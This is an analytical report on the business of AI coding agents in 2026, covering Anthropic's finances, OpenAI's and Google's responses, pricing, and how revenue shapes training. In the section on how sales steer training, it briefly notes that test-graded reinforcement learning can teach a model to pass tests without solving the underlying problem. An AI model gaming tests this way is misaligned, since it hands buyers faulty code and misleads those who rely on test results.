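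Lenders have relied on a guarantee from Broadcom as well as on Anthropic's revenue. *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that three banks and the investment firm Blackstone arranged $63 billion for a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom will cover part of the lenders' losses, up to about $43 billion. The guarantee suggests that lenders doubted whether Anthropic's income would last. But Luria, the D.A. Davidson analyst, says Broadcom has to offer such support to compete with Nvidia, which helps some of its large customers borrow.

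Because the contracts require Anthropic to pay for machines whether or not it uses them, training a model on idle ones costs little extra. If programmers bought less than expected, the company could use the spare machines to train larger models until its cash ran out. A fall in coding revenue might therefore increase research at first and reduce it later.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI raised its capital mainly on the strength of ChatGPT, which had about 100 million paying customers by the autumn of 2026, or 8.5% of its weekly users. It has also started selling advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI's revenue rose by about half in the third quarter, to $10 billion, while its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The loss was about $13.5 billion with share-based pay included, as it is in Anthropic's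 accounts, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). All these figures come from leaks or investor presentations, whereas Anthropic published its own in a regulatory filing.

On the larger figure, OpenAI's revenue covered about 43% of its third-quarter costs, compared with 97% for Anthropic. Coding revenue covered little of OpenAI's costs. TickerTrends' shaky August estimate of Codex revenue, $8.8 billion a year, comes to $2.2 billion a quarter, less than a tenth of those costs.

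Investors have to pay for the rest. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to people familiar with its finances cited in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2026 figure is about 80% more than it had forecast, and it burned $8 billion in 2025. The forecast for 2027 assumes that revenue triples to $105 billion. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and spending stayed the same, the company would burn $75 billion.

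OpenAI has found it harder to raise money than Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reports that it first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had secured only about $15 billion. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that their valuations should not be within 20% of each other. This is consistent with investors favouring a developer whose customers cover most of its costs, but the two companies differ in more than coding. OpenAI also serves about a billion people who pay nothing, and it has postponed its own share listing. It still had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, enough to cover the cash it expects to burn in 2027.

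Google can pay for its models without coding customers or outside investors. Its parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its revenue from advertising, and Google released its first Gemini models in 2023, two years before its coding tool Antigravity. If its coding products failed, Google might spend its money differently, but it could still fund new models.

### What investors would have funded anyway

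Investors funded frontier models long before coding agents brought in much money. Google invested $2 billion in Anthropic in 2023, when the company's annual revenue was $41 million. By October 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion, and Anthropic had just raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Claude Code's annualized revenue was then around $1 billion. These investors were paying for expected growth rather than existing income, though coding may already have influenced them, because Anthropic was selling its models to other makers of coding tools.

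Without Claude Code, which contributed about 20%, Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would have been about $26.6 billion, more than ten times the $2.5 billion of a year earlier. If coding of every kind, including what customers build through the API, made up half of revenue, the other half would still be $16.6 billion, more than six times the earlier figure. That share is well above the estimates so far. If this coding revenue earned average margins, losing it would have increased the first-half operating loss from $0.7 billion to about $6.1 billion. OpenAI lost more than twice that amount in a single quarter and still found investors.

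The subtraction probably understates coding's importance. According to Financial Express, more than half of the Anthropic customers who had spent at least $100,000 over the past year used both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications in the third quarter, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. Some of them may have come for Claude Code and then bought other services. Anthropic also had no consumer product the size of OpenAI's ChatGPT to attract investors.

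The expansion during 2026 seems to depend more on revenue. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had a run-rate of $9 billion and minimum purchase commitments of about $55 billion. Its run-rate had reached about $47 billion by the end of May, and its commitments had risen to $265.6 billion by the end of June. Suppliers probably would not have reserved that much capacity for a company still earning $9 billion a year. But OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, in January 2025, before either Claude Code or Codex was on sale. Plans on that scale therefore did not require coding revenue, though a plan is less binding than a contract. Coding revenue probably did more to let Anthropic join in such spending than to make the spending possible.

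## Why do buyers of coding tools reward the strongest model?

A small improvement in a model can greatly increase the number of long tasks that a coding agent finishes. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing a task of n steps is pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, it finishes 37% of 100-step tasks. At 99.5%, it finishes 61%.

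| Reliability per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

A programmer who wants one line of code would hardly notice whether a model is right 99% or 99.5% of the time. But if an agent has to get each of 500 steps right to complete a task, the same difference in accuracy per step makes the better agent about twelve times as likely to succeed.

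Failed attempts also waste the programmer's time, which can cost more than the model. Suppose each attempt at a 100-step task costs $10 in model fees and $50 in time spent briefing the agent and checking its work. A finished task then costs $164 on average with a model that succeeds 37% of the time, and $99 with one that succeeds 61% of the time. The buyer could pay up to $49 per attempt for the better model, nearly five times the price, before the weaker one was cheaper overall. If automatic tests did all the checking and briefing took no time, that limit would fall to about $17.

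In practice, agents correct many of their own mistakes. If two agents get 99% and 99.5% of steps right and each repairs 80% of its mistakes, their effective reliability rises to 99.8% and 99.9%. Their success rates on 100-step tasks then rise to 82% and 90%, which narrows the gap between them from 24 percentage points to 9. On 500-step tasks, however, they succeed 37% and 61% of the time, so the gap returns when buyers assign longer tasks. The ability to notice mistakes is also a strength of the model. Repairing 90% of mistakes instead of 80% halves the number that remain, which helps as much as making half as many.

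Real mistakes are not independent and may cluster in a few hard tasks. If they do, agents finish more tasks than the formula predicts, and a weaker model may do just as well on the easy tasks.

### Revenue from new models

Anthropic's customers move to new models quickly. Over 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from "model versions released in the six months ended September 30, 2026", according to the S-1, as quoted by the finance newsletter OnlyCFO. This confirms Azhar's (2026) reading in *Anthropic’s S-1 in charts* that models no more than six months old bring in most of the company's revenue. He concludes that new models seem to be the key to growth.

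The figure doesn't show how much revenue Anthropic would have lost without those models. Customers can often move from one Claude model to the next by changing a setting, and some would have kept paying for the old one. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that Anthropic also claims each new version of Claude has increased sales. This is more direct evidence, but Anthropic was selling shares when it made the claim.

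Research resembles a running cost when each model is soon replaced. Most software companies develop a product once and sell it for years, as OnlyCFO points out, whereas Anthropic has to keep replacing its models. Serving paying customers cost Anthropic about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Counting half of research and development as a cost of those sales would raise the share to about 45%. The choice of half is arbitrary, but the calculation shows how much the margin depends on leaving research out of the cost of sales.

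Anthropic's existing customers have also increased their spending. Its net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, Financial Express reports, meaning that customers from a year earlier were together paying about nine times as much. Snowflake reported about 150% when it went public, according to Protos' *Anthropic outranks most IPOs in history*. Anthropic's figure includes every customer that paid at least $1 in the same quarter of the previous year, except subscribers to its Pro and Max plans.

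High revenue retention is better evidence of rising use than of loyalty, because revenue can grow even when many customers leave. If ten customers paid $100 each last year, and five left while the other five increased their spending to $1,800 each, retention would still be 900%. The measure also starts from a period when coding agents were new and companies were only trying them out.

### How easily customers can switch

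Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, as Muppidi and Hirsch note in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (2026). Those who pay by use can leave just by sending their requests to another provider.

Some buyers plan to reward the strongest model. The database company MongoDB uses three AI coding tools, including Claude Code, and buys them for one year at a time. According to 許, its chief executive, CJ Desai, wants to be able to switch if Gemini or Codex does better. Michael Turrin, an analyst at the bank Wells Fargo, expects programmers to choose the most capable model eventually and thinks Microsoft must offer them more than a low price.

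Analysts disagree about how hard it is to switch models. Lasn, in *Anthropic Has No Moat*, argues that a customer can replace one model with another in an afternoon, because the customer's software, instructions and data stay on its own computers. Lasn is a programmer who uses Claude every day and considers its models the best he has tried. PitchBook argues that switching is hard because large companies have built Claude Code into their compliance procedures and the systems that test and release their software, and changing the model doesn't undo that work. It estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, while the costs of switching last.

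In the first half of 2026, the cost of Claude Code per user more than doubled among more than 200 companies tracked by the data firm Weave, yet the number of active users tripled, according to a report by The Information that Huxiu relays. Many engineers refused to change tools. Their refusal fits PitchBook's argument, but they may also have stayed because they thought Claude was still the strongest model.

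Heavy users often avoid choosing between tools by using several. 虎嗅网's *Codex500万用户福利被怼“作秀”，Claude Code 吃掉近九成Token，OpenAI 抢用户败在“小气”上？* (2026) describes a ranking of 100 heavy users, of whom 96 used Claude Code, 43 used Codex and 40 used more than one tool. The sample is small and the users chose to take part. Several programmers in the same article switched to Codex because they reached Claude's usage limits. One of them had to rewrite the plugins he had built for Claude, which probably took longer than Lasn's afternoon.

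In summer 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models, and the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone, according to Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra. He told ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that teams with a replacement plan barely noticed the shutdown, while the others had to scramble. In a poll of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, 47% said their companies would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service.

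### The slowdown in the third quarter of 2026

If buyers reward the strongest model, a developer's growth should slow when its rivals' models improve. Anthropic's revenue grew 132% in the first quarter of 2026, 144% in the second and 47% in the third, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*.

Growth in the first half of the year was unusually fast. Asianet Newsable also reports that third-quarter revenue was up 1,127% on a year earlier. These growth rates imply revenue of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $2.0 billion in the fourth, an increase of 48%. Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026 was therefore close to its rate before the surge.

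thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to the relative quality of Anthropic's models. Users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, he writes, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. But OpenAI had not yet released Astra on 22 August, so it can have affected at most the last five or six weeks of the quarter. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 fits the timing better. After its release, OpenAI announced a series of user milestones for Codex and its office agent, ChatGPT Work, rising from 6 million to 10 million in July. By late August its coding and work agents had about 20 million weekly users, according to internal data that Huxiu cites.

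OpenAI's revenue also supports this explanation. It grew by 18% in the second quarter and by about 50% in the third, while Anthropic's growth fell by two-thirds. A seasonal dip in demand, which thezvi mentions as another possible cause, should have slowed both companies. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also sells consumer subscriptions and advertising.

Huxiu offers a different explanation, that Claude Code had already won most of the programmers who were easy to convert. By June, its users were spending about 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic's research. If few such programmers were left, that should have held back Codex too, unless most of its growth came from other professions. That is possible, since office workers were joining Codex more than three times as fast as programmers. OpenAI no longer publishes the separate Codex user numbers that would settle the question.

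The monthly figures make lasting saturation less likely. Anthropic's run-rate rose by only about $6 billion in August and September together, then by $10 billion in October. Growth would probably not have recovered so soon if the market had run out of customers. It may have recovered because a seasonal dip ended or because better models arrived, and by late October Anthropic's flagship was the newer Opus 5.5.

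Data-retention terms may also have reduced Anthropic's sales, a problem that thezvi says the S-1 discusses for its Fable model. Companies that forbid suppliers to store their code might avoid Fable, but they could still buy Opus, so the terms are unlikely to explain much of the slowdown. Price cuts had a small effect. Anthropic estimates that they cost it $600 million, without which third-quarter growth would have been about 52%.

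Stronger rivals therefore probably explain part of the slowdown, and the rest looks more like a return to an earlier growth rate than a collapse in demand. Published figures aren't enough to separate the two more exactly.

### How sales steer training

In the filing, as quoted by Lasn, Anthropic says its strategy "prioritizes model capability as a principal source of differentiation". Developers improve coding capability largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

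The developer gives the model a program with a bug and has it try to fix the bug many times. Tests then grade each attempt. In one common method, a passing attempt scores 1 and a failing one scores 0. If three of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.375. Training makes the choices in the three successful attempts more likely, because they scored 0.625 above the average, and the choices in the other five less likely, because they scored 0.375 below it. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

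Developers need a steady supply of training tasks that their current models solve only some of the time. As models improve, old tasks become too easy to be useful. Developers write some new ones themselves and buy others from specialist suppliers. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such training environments over the following year. Coding revenue can help pay for these purchases, and the longer tasks that customers now give agents show developers which skills the new training tasks should cover.

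This method favours what tests can measure. A model may learn to pass the tests without solving the underlying problem, and few tests check whether other programmers can maintain the code. Buyers discover such faults only later, so for a while they may also reward a model that produces them.

Customers' own work would be a valuable source of training tasks, but contracts restrict its use. Anthropic's consumer terms, revised in August 2025, let it train on the chats and Claude Code sessions of individual subscribers who allow this. Its commercial terms, which cover companies and API customers, prohibit training on their content. Anthropic therefore probably cannot train on much of its best-paid coding work.

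These restrictions weaken one argument for a lasting advantage. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* argues that usage improves leading developers' models and tools, which in turn attracts more usage. Lasn objects that Claude doesn't work better for him because other people use it. Even without training on business customers' code, a developer can learn from complaints, cancelled subscriptions and individual users' sessions. But a rival without customers can buy similar training tasks.

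Luria, the D.A. Davidson analyst, considers coding central to improving models in general, 許 reports. Anthropic has since applied Claude Code's way of working to office tasks in a product called Cowork. Developers thus have two commercial reasons to train on code: programmers pay for the results, and some of the skills may help sell products for other kinds of work.

### Cheaper models

Buyers have less reason to pay for the strongest model when a cheaper one can do the job. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months on average, according to TechCentral.ie. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing start-up Z.ai, was four to six times cheaper than frontier models in July 2026, and one ranking placed it second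 in web development, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI, Anthropic Speed Toward IPOs Amid Growing Scrutiny of Token Payments*.

Sellers of closed models have cut prices too. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Morningstar calculates that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents for the same amount of text.

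The average price customers pay fell by more than half over the summer, from $2.07 per million tokens in May to $0.97 at the end of August, according to a Silicon Data index cited in AI Central's *Paying For Potential*. AI Central attributes the drop to open-weight models and software that sends work to cheaper models, and says no leading developer had announced a price cut. But OpenAI cut prices in July, so the fall probably reflects both lower prices and a move to cheaper models.

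The newest models still sold at far higher prices. Claude Mythos cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens in June, according to 虎嗅网. At that price, the input for a hundred-step task whose prompts total 10.9 million tokens would cost about $270 before any discount for repeated text, compared with about $11 at the August average.

The price of a task depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as the price per token. In one programmer's test, Codex used about 72,000 tokens to complete a job for which Claude Code needed about 235,000. Claude's tokens would have had to cost less than a third as much as Codex's for the two bills to match. A cheap model that makes more mistakes can also lose its price advantage if it needs repeated attempts and extra checking.

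Customers who had encouraged heavy use of AI began to scrutinize these costs in 2026. The Daily Upside reports that Microsoft and Salesforce joined Uber and Meta in rationing employees' use of advanced models, and that some companies moved work to cheaper Chinese models such as DeepSeek. Axios warned in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that Anthropic could suffer more than its competitors because it depends heavily on business customers.

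Buyers can use more than one model through routing, in which software sends easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to a strong model. If the strong model costs five times as much and only a fifth of the work needs it, routing costs 64% less than using the strong model for everything. The strong model still accounts for 56% of the spending, though it handles only 20% of the work.

Data from Vercel, a platform that gives programmers access to many models, show a similar split. Open-weight models processed 13% of the text on Vercel in April 2026 and more than half in August, according to TechCentral.ie, yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Since Anthropic's models handled less than half of the text, customers paid on average at least roughly twice as much per token for them as for other models. Vercel's users can change models easily, so companies with a single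 supplier may behave differently.

Buyers therefore seem to move easy work to cheaper models first and keep the strongest models for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. This protects the leading developer's income only while its model stays ahead. If open-weight models continue to trail by about four months, a developer has roughly four months to charge a premium for a new capability before a much cheaper model can match it.

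## How did rival developers respond to Claude Code?

OpenAI and Google both put more people and money into coding in 2026. OpenAI's leaders told employees that Anthropic's success was one reason for this, and Google's chief executive admitted that his company was behind. Microsoft trained its own cheap coding models. There is much less evidence that Meta and xAI responded. Some of the new models and tools would probably have come out anyway, since developers start work on them months before release.

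### OpenAI's late start on agents

OpenAI worked on code long before Anthropic had a coding product. In 2021 it trained a model, also called Codex, that powered the first version of GitHub Copilot. Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI, in Duel With Anthropic, Doubles Down on AI That Writes Software* that ChatGPT later owed much of its commercial success to programmers. They also report that competition from Anthropic led OpenAI to work on features for code editors and tools for larger programming jobs. These tools were still in development, so OpenAI had probably begun to react to Anthropic before releasing the present Codex.

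OpenAI released Codex in April 2025, two months after Claude Code came out. OpenAI treated it as a research project and gave it far fewer resources than ChatGPT, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026). Codex worked poorly on Windows, and programmers thought Claude was better at understanding large codebases.

Few programmers used Codex at first. In a survey by JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, 18% of respondents used Claude Code at work by January 2026 and 3% used Codex (cited in Vaughan, *AI Coding Agent Adoption in 2026*, 2026). Codex was also less well known, but that explains only part of the gap. About a third of those who had heard of Claude Code used it at work, compared with a ninth of those who had heard of Codex.

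OpenAI's best-known alarm that winter was about Google rather than Claude Code. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "code red" after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, but *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who runs the company's applications business, told reporters the model was not a direct result of the code red. Executives have a motive to deny that they rushed a product, but a few weeks is too short to develop a frontier model from scratch, so GPT-5.2 must already have been well under way.

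Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, also denied that the code red had changed his team's work. He told Kahn (*OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, 2026) that the team was small and had turned down many projects from the start. GPT-5.3 Codex and a Codex desktop app, both released in February 2026, therefore look more like results of existing plans than a sudden reaction to Claude Code.

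The evidence for a reaction is much stronger in March. At a company-wide meeting, Simo called Anthropic's gains a "wake-up call" and warned against distraction by "side quests", according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, citing The Wall Street Journal. She said that Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were choosing which work to deprioritize. She added that OpenAI was acting "as if it's a code red", this time with Anthropic as the rival. Her remarks carry more weight than a message to investors would, because she was speaking to employees, who would soon see whether the company followed through.

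OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of the popular open-source agent OpenClaw, in February. It also placed engineers with consulting firms and other partners to bring its tools into more businesses. In April it updated Codex to operate other programs in the background on a user's computer. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI ratchets up Codex's agentic capabilities to rival Claude Code* (2026) presents the update as a counterattack on Anthropic.

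OpenAI did not release its main models at shorter intervals after the March meeting. It released GPT-5.2 in December, GPT-5.3 Codex in February, GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 in July. The change of priorities is therefore clearer in its products and spending than in its release dates.

### How fast Codex grew

Codex had about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026. OpenAI said in early March that the number had more than tripled since the release of GPT-5.3 Codex, to 1.6 million, and that the amount of text Codex processed each week had grown fivefold. The average user's consumption therefore rose too, by up to two-thirds. (虎嗅网 gives fewer than 1 million users for the whole first quarter, which conflicts with OpenAI's figure.)

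The next doubling in Codex users took three weeks (Vaughan, *Codex at Four Million*, 2026). At the start of June, Codex had more than 5 million users (OpenAI, *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone*, 2026). OpenAI later began to count Codex together with ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks (董, *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*).

| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | What the figure covers | Source |
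|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | about 0.6 million | Codex | 虎嗅网 |
| Early March | over 1.6 million | Codex | Kahn |
| 31 March | over 2 million | Codex | Vaughan |
| 21 April | 4 million | Codex | Vaughan |
| 2 June | over 5 million | Codex | OpenAI |
| Mid-July | over 8 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 董 |
| Late August | about 20 million | Coding and work agents | Huxiu |

The last two rows are not comparable with the others. If the number of office workers, who were a fifth of Codex's users in June, had kept growing exactly three times as fast as the number of programmers, roughly 9 million (if the growth compounds) to 13 million of August's 20 million users would have been programmers. In either case, the number of programmers using OpenAI's agents would have at least doubled since June.

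All these counts come from OpenAI, and a weekly user may have tried the tool only once. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) warns that the June report was meant to win back attention from Claude while both companies prepared to sell shares.

Codex grew quickly, but it is harder to tell how it compares with Claude Code. The JetBrains survey puts the ratio of Codex to Claude Code at one to six in January, before the desktop app. TickerTrends' August estimates, which are shaky for Codex, would put Codex's revenue at a little over half of Claude Code's. *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* (Bratton) finds that Claude Code remained dominant among companies even after their costs surged.

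### The closure of Sora

On 24 March 2026, about a week after Simo's speech, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora, its video-generation app. The company said it wanted to narrow its focus and its use of staff and computing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). It told CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs, according to *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*. OpenAI did not mention coding in either explanation.

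Press reports link OpenAI's closure of its video app, Sora, to competition over coding products. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that OpenAI had moved Sora's computing capacity to a new model before it announced the closure. The model, code-named Spud, powers coding and enterprise products. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app* also describes the closure as part of an effort to compete with Anthropic for businesses and programmers.

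Estimates of how much capacity this freed differ by a factor of 15. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* puts Sora's losses at about $1 million a day, while Sacra's *Why Sora failed* puts the cost of generating video at $15 million a day. Sacra also estimates that a ten-second clip cost $1.30 and took 40 minutes of chip time, figures that can be used to roughly check these estimates.

At $1.30 a clip, $1 million a day pays for about 770,000 clips, enough to keep about 21,000 chips running constantly. The higher estimate of $15 million a day implies 11.5 million clips and 320,000 chips. But Sora's app had about 1 million daily users at its peak and soon had fewer than half as many. Those remaining users would have had to average more than 23 clips a day to reach the higher estimate, when free users could make only about five. Other companies could also generate clips through the API, and the $1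 million is a loss after Sora's revenue, so the true cost was higher than that. It was probably still much closer to $1 million than to $15 million.

A loss of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, less than 1% of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. OpenAI also lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney before any money had changed hands. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora.

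Sora had other problems. Its downloads had fallen 45% by January, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) adds that the app exposed OpenAI to copyright claims and complaints about fake videos of public figures, which the company had reason to settle before a share sale. OpenAI might well have cut Sora back without any competition from Claude Code. But at the time of Simo's speech it still planned to put video generation into ChatGPT, and a week later it dropped that too. Demand for coding and business products probably explains why it made such deep cuts so quickly. The researchers behind Sora kept working on simulations of the physical world, for use in robotics, rather than moving to coding.

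OpenAI also retreated from other consumer products. It scaled back its plans for shopping in ChatGPT, and in July it began phasing out its Atlas browser on the same day it merged the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app.

### More use for the same price

OpenAI also competed by letting subscribers do more for the same fee. It reset the usage limits on Codex subscriptions when Codex reached 3 million weekly users, again at 4 million, and again when its agents reached 8 million in July. A subscriber who had just used up a week's allowance got another one free with each reset. OpenAI had also removed a separate limit on use within any five-hour period.

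Anthropic responded to the July surge. Within hours of OpenAI announcing that it had 7 million users, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% and extended a promotional price for its Fable 5 model, 董 reports. For a subscriber who uses the full allowance, the higher limit cuts the price per unit of work by a third.

These offers used scarce capacity. In the 48 hours after GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI's traffic reached about twice its previous peak. OpenAI made the model run more efficiently, which gave each subscriber about 10% more capacity. It also cut the amount of text the model could consider at once from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, because the larger limit had caused unexpected billing problems.

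A developer can make money on a subscription even with a generous allowance. Suppose a $200 subscription includes use that would cost $1,000 through the API. If the computing costs the developer 15% of the API price, roughly Anthropic's ratio of serving costs to revenue, the developer spends $150 and keeps $50. If the computing costs 30%, the developer spends $300 and loses $100. OpenAI's ratio may be higher than Anthropic's. Either company also gives up revenue when demand exceeds capacity, because it could have sold the same computing at the full API price.

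OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in two versions, Astra and Sol, on 17 November, then found that a billing error had deducted too little from most subscribers' allowances. After the correction, customers exhaust their Codex allowance 40% faster with Astra and 25% faster with Sol, according to Clubic's *OpenAI corrige une erreur et réduit votre quota Codex avec GPT-6.2*. If each task now uses that much more of the allowance, a subscription buys 29% less work with Astra and 20% less with Sol than it did the week before.

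Some subscribers called this a disguised price rise. OpenAI said the new models still allowed more use than the ones they replaced, and gave subscribers another reset as an apology. From December, most paying subscribers will have a single quota for ChatGPT, Work and Codex, which will make it even harder to work out what OpenAI charges for coding.

### Google

Google formed a team in spring 2026 to improve Gemini's coding, partly because its researchers thought Anthropic's tools were better. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, citing The Information, names the team's leader as Sebastian Borgeaud, who previously ran the first and largest stage of training for Google's models. The team worked on long tasks such as writing a program from scratch.

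Google co-founder Sergey Brin wrote in an internal memo that the company "must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution", and he required every engineer on Gemini to use the company's agents for complex work. In April, just after Anthropic previewed its powerful Mythos model, he also addressed hundreds of employees and urged Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, to move faster, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026).

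Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in May that the company was "a bit behind" in agentic coding. Search Engine Journal's *Pichai Says Google Is ‘A Bit Behind’ On Agentic Coding* reports that he considered Gemini good at producing a simple web page in one attempt but weaker on long tasks in complex codebases. He attributed the gap partly to Google's lack of products that programmers used every day, which would have supplied training data. He said Anthropic had gained from its relationship with Cursor.

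Google was trying to fill that gap with Antigravity. In May it announced Antigravity 2.0, a separate desktop application for running agents. Pichai said that use inside Google was doubling every week. That growth can't last long, since ten weeks of doubling would multiply use about a thousandfold. He also said that this internal use was helping the models improve, and Google doesn't need customers' permission to train on data from its own engineers. Antigravity was still small outside Google. In the JetBrains survey, 6% of programmers used it at work in January.

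Google delayed its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, because it wanted to catch up in coding. It had promised the model for June, but the model's coding fell short of the company's goals, and an attempt to fix this by changing the training data had disappointing results, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Nothing is on Fire at Google* (Dias, 2026). *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier* (Southern, 2026) reports that on a July earnings call, Pichai named coding as an area to improve and said that Google needed Gemini 4 to compete at the next frontier. Gemini 3.5 Pro still hadn't appeared in Google's list of API releases by late September.

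Over the same summer, Google released two smaller Gemini models and other models for speech, video, music and robotics. Nothing connects these releases with Claude Code. They suggest that Google, unlike OpenAI, did not give up other products to concentrate on coding. On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, initially with restricted access. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) describes the model as aimed at the kind of work in which Pichai had said Google was behind.

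In August, Google was also in talks to spend more than $1.5 billion to hire staff from Mechanize, a start-up with about 35 people, and license its technology, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026). Mechanize builds the graded programming tasks on which coding agents train. The price would be three times the start-up's valuation earlier in the year, or about $43 million per employee, although Google would hire only some of them. The licence would not be exclusive, so Mechanize could keep selling to Google's rivals. Both companies declined to comment, and the terms could still change.

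In the same week, Demis Hassabis stepped aside as head of Google DeepMind and became its chair. His deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had helped to direct the coding effort, replaced him. The Business Times, drawing on interviews with seven people who know about Gemini's development, links the change to Google's wish to have the best model. Claude Code can't explain the whole change, because although Gemini lagged in coding, among other areas, Google has been taking control away from DeepMind since it bought the laboratory in 2014. Google's later reorganisation of its coding team was more clearly a response to a rival. According to 华尔街见闻's *谷歌正对新的AI编码工具“突击队”进行重组*, Google wanted to catch Anthropic in the most profitable use of AI.

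### Microsoft

Microsoft competed on cost. On 2 June 2026 it introduced MAI-Code-1-Flash, its first in-house coding model, and added it to every tier of GitHub Copilot. Microsoft compared the small model with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. In Microsoft's own tests, MAI-Code-1-Flash scored higher on all four coding benchmarks, by 16 points on one of them, according to Tech Times' *Microsoft's First In-House Coding Model Beats Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026).

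An updated version soon cut the price by 73%, from $0.75 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $4.50 to $1.20 per million output tokens. 24tv.ua's *Microsoft выпустила собственную модель для написания кода* also lists a price of $0.02 per million tokens for input that the system has stored from earlier steps. The 10.9 million input tokens in the hundred-step task described earlier would cost $2.18 at the full rate, or about 26 cents if the system stored all the repeated text.

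Microsoft pays other developers when Copilot customers use those developers' models, so a cheap model of its own lets it keep more of the money from easy work. Microsoft would have this motive, and would want to depend less on OpenAI, even if Claude Code had failed.

Claude Code probably made the problem more urgent. Bratton reports that companies switched to it in large numbers between late 2025 and early 2026, often from Copilot. But Microsoft attributes the later price cut to more efficient training and operation, and the cut followed the release of several other cheap models, including GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Competition from those models is therefore a more likely cause of the cut than competition from Claude Code.

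### Meta and xAI

Meta's documented changes concern how its own engineers work. In April 2026 it was aiming for AI to write about 75% of its new code by mid-year, the share Google had just reported, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Meta also tracked how many tokens its employees used, and later told them to be more selective. These steps don't show that Meta changed its own models or release plans to compete with Claude Code.

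There is even less evidence on how xAI, now called SpaceXAI, responded. The company makes the Grok models, which compete with Claude, but its best-documented role in the coding boom is supplying compute to Anthropic. It therefore earns money when Claude Code's growth keeps Anthropic short of compute.

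## Who else gains a reason to want faster progress?

A company that builds a coding tool on another company's model depends on a supplier that may sell a competing tool. Cursor and Windsurf, two similar code editors, were both in this position, and each ended up strengthening a larger company that trains its own models. Investors, employees, customers, governments and compute suppliers can also gain from stronger models, but their influence over how fast developers work varies widely.

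### Windsurf

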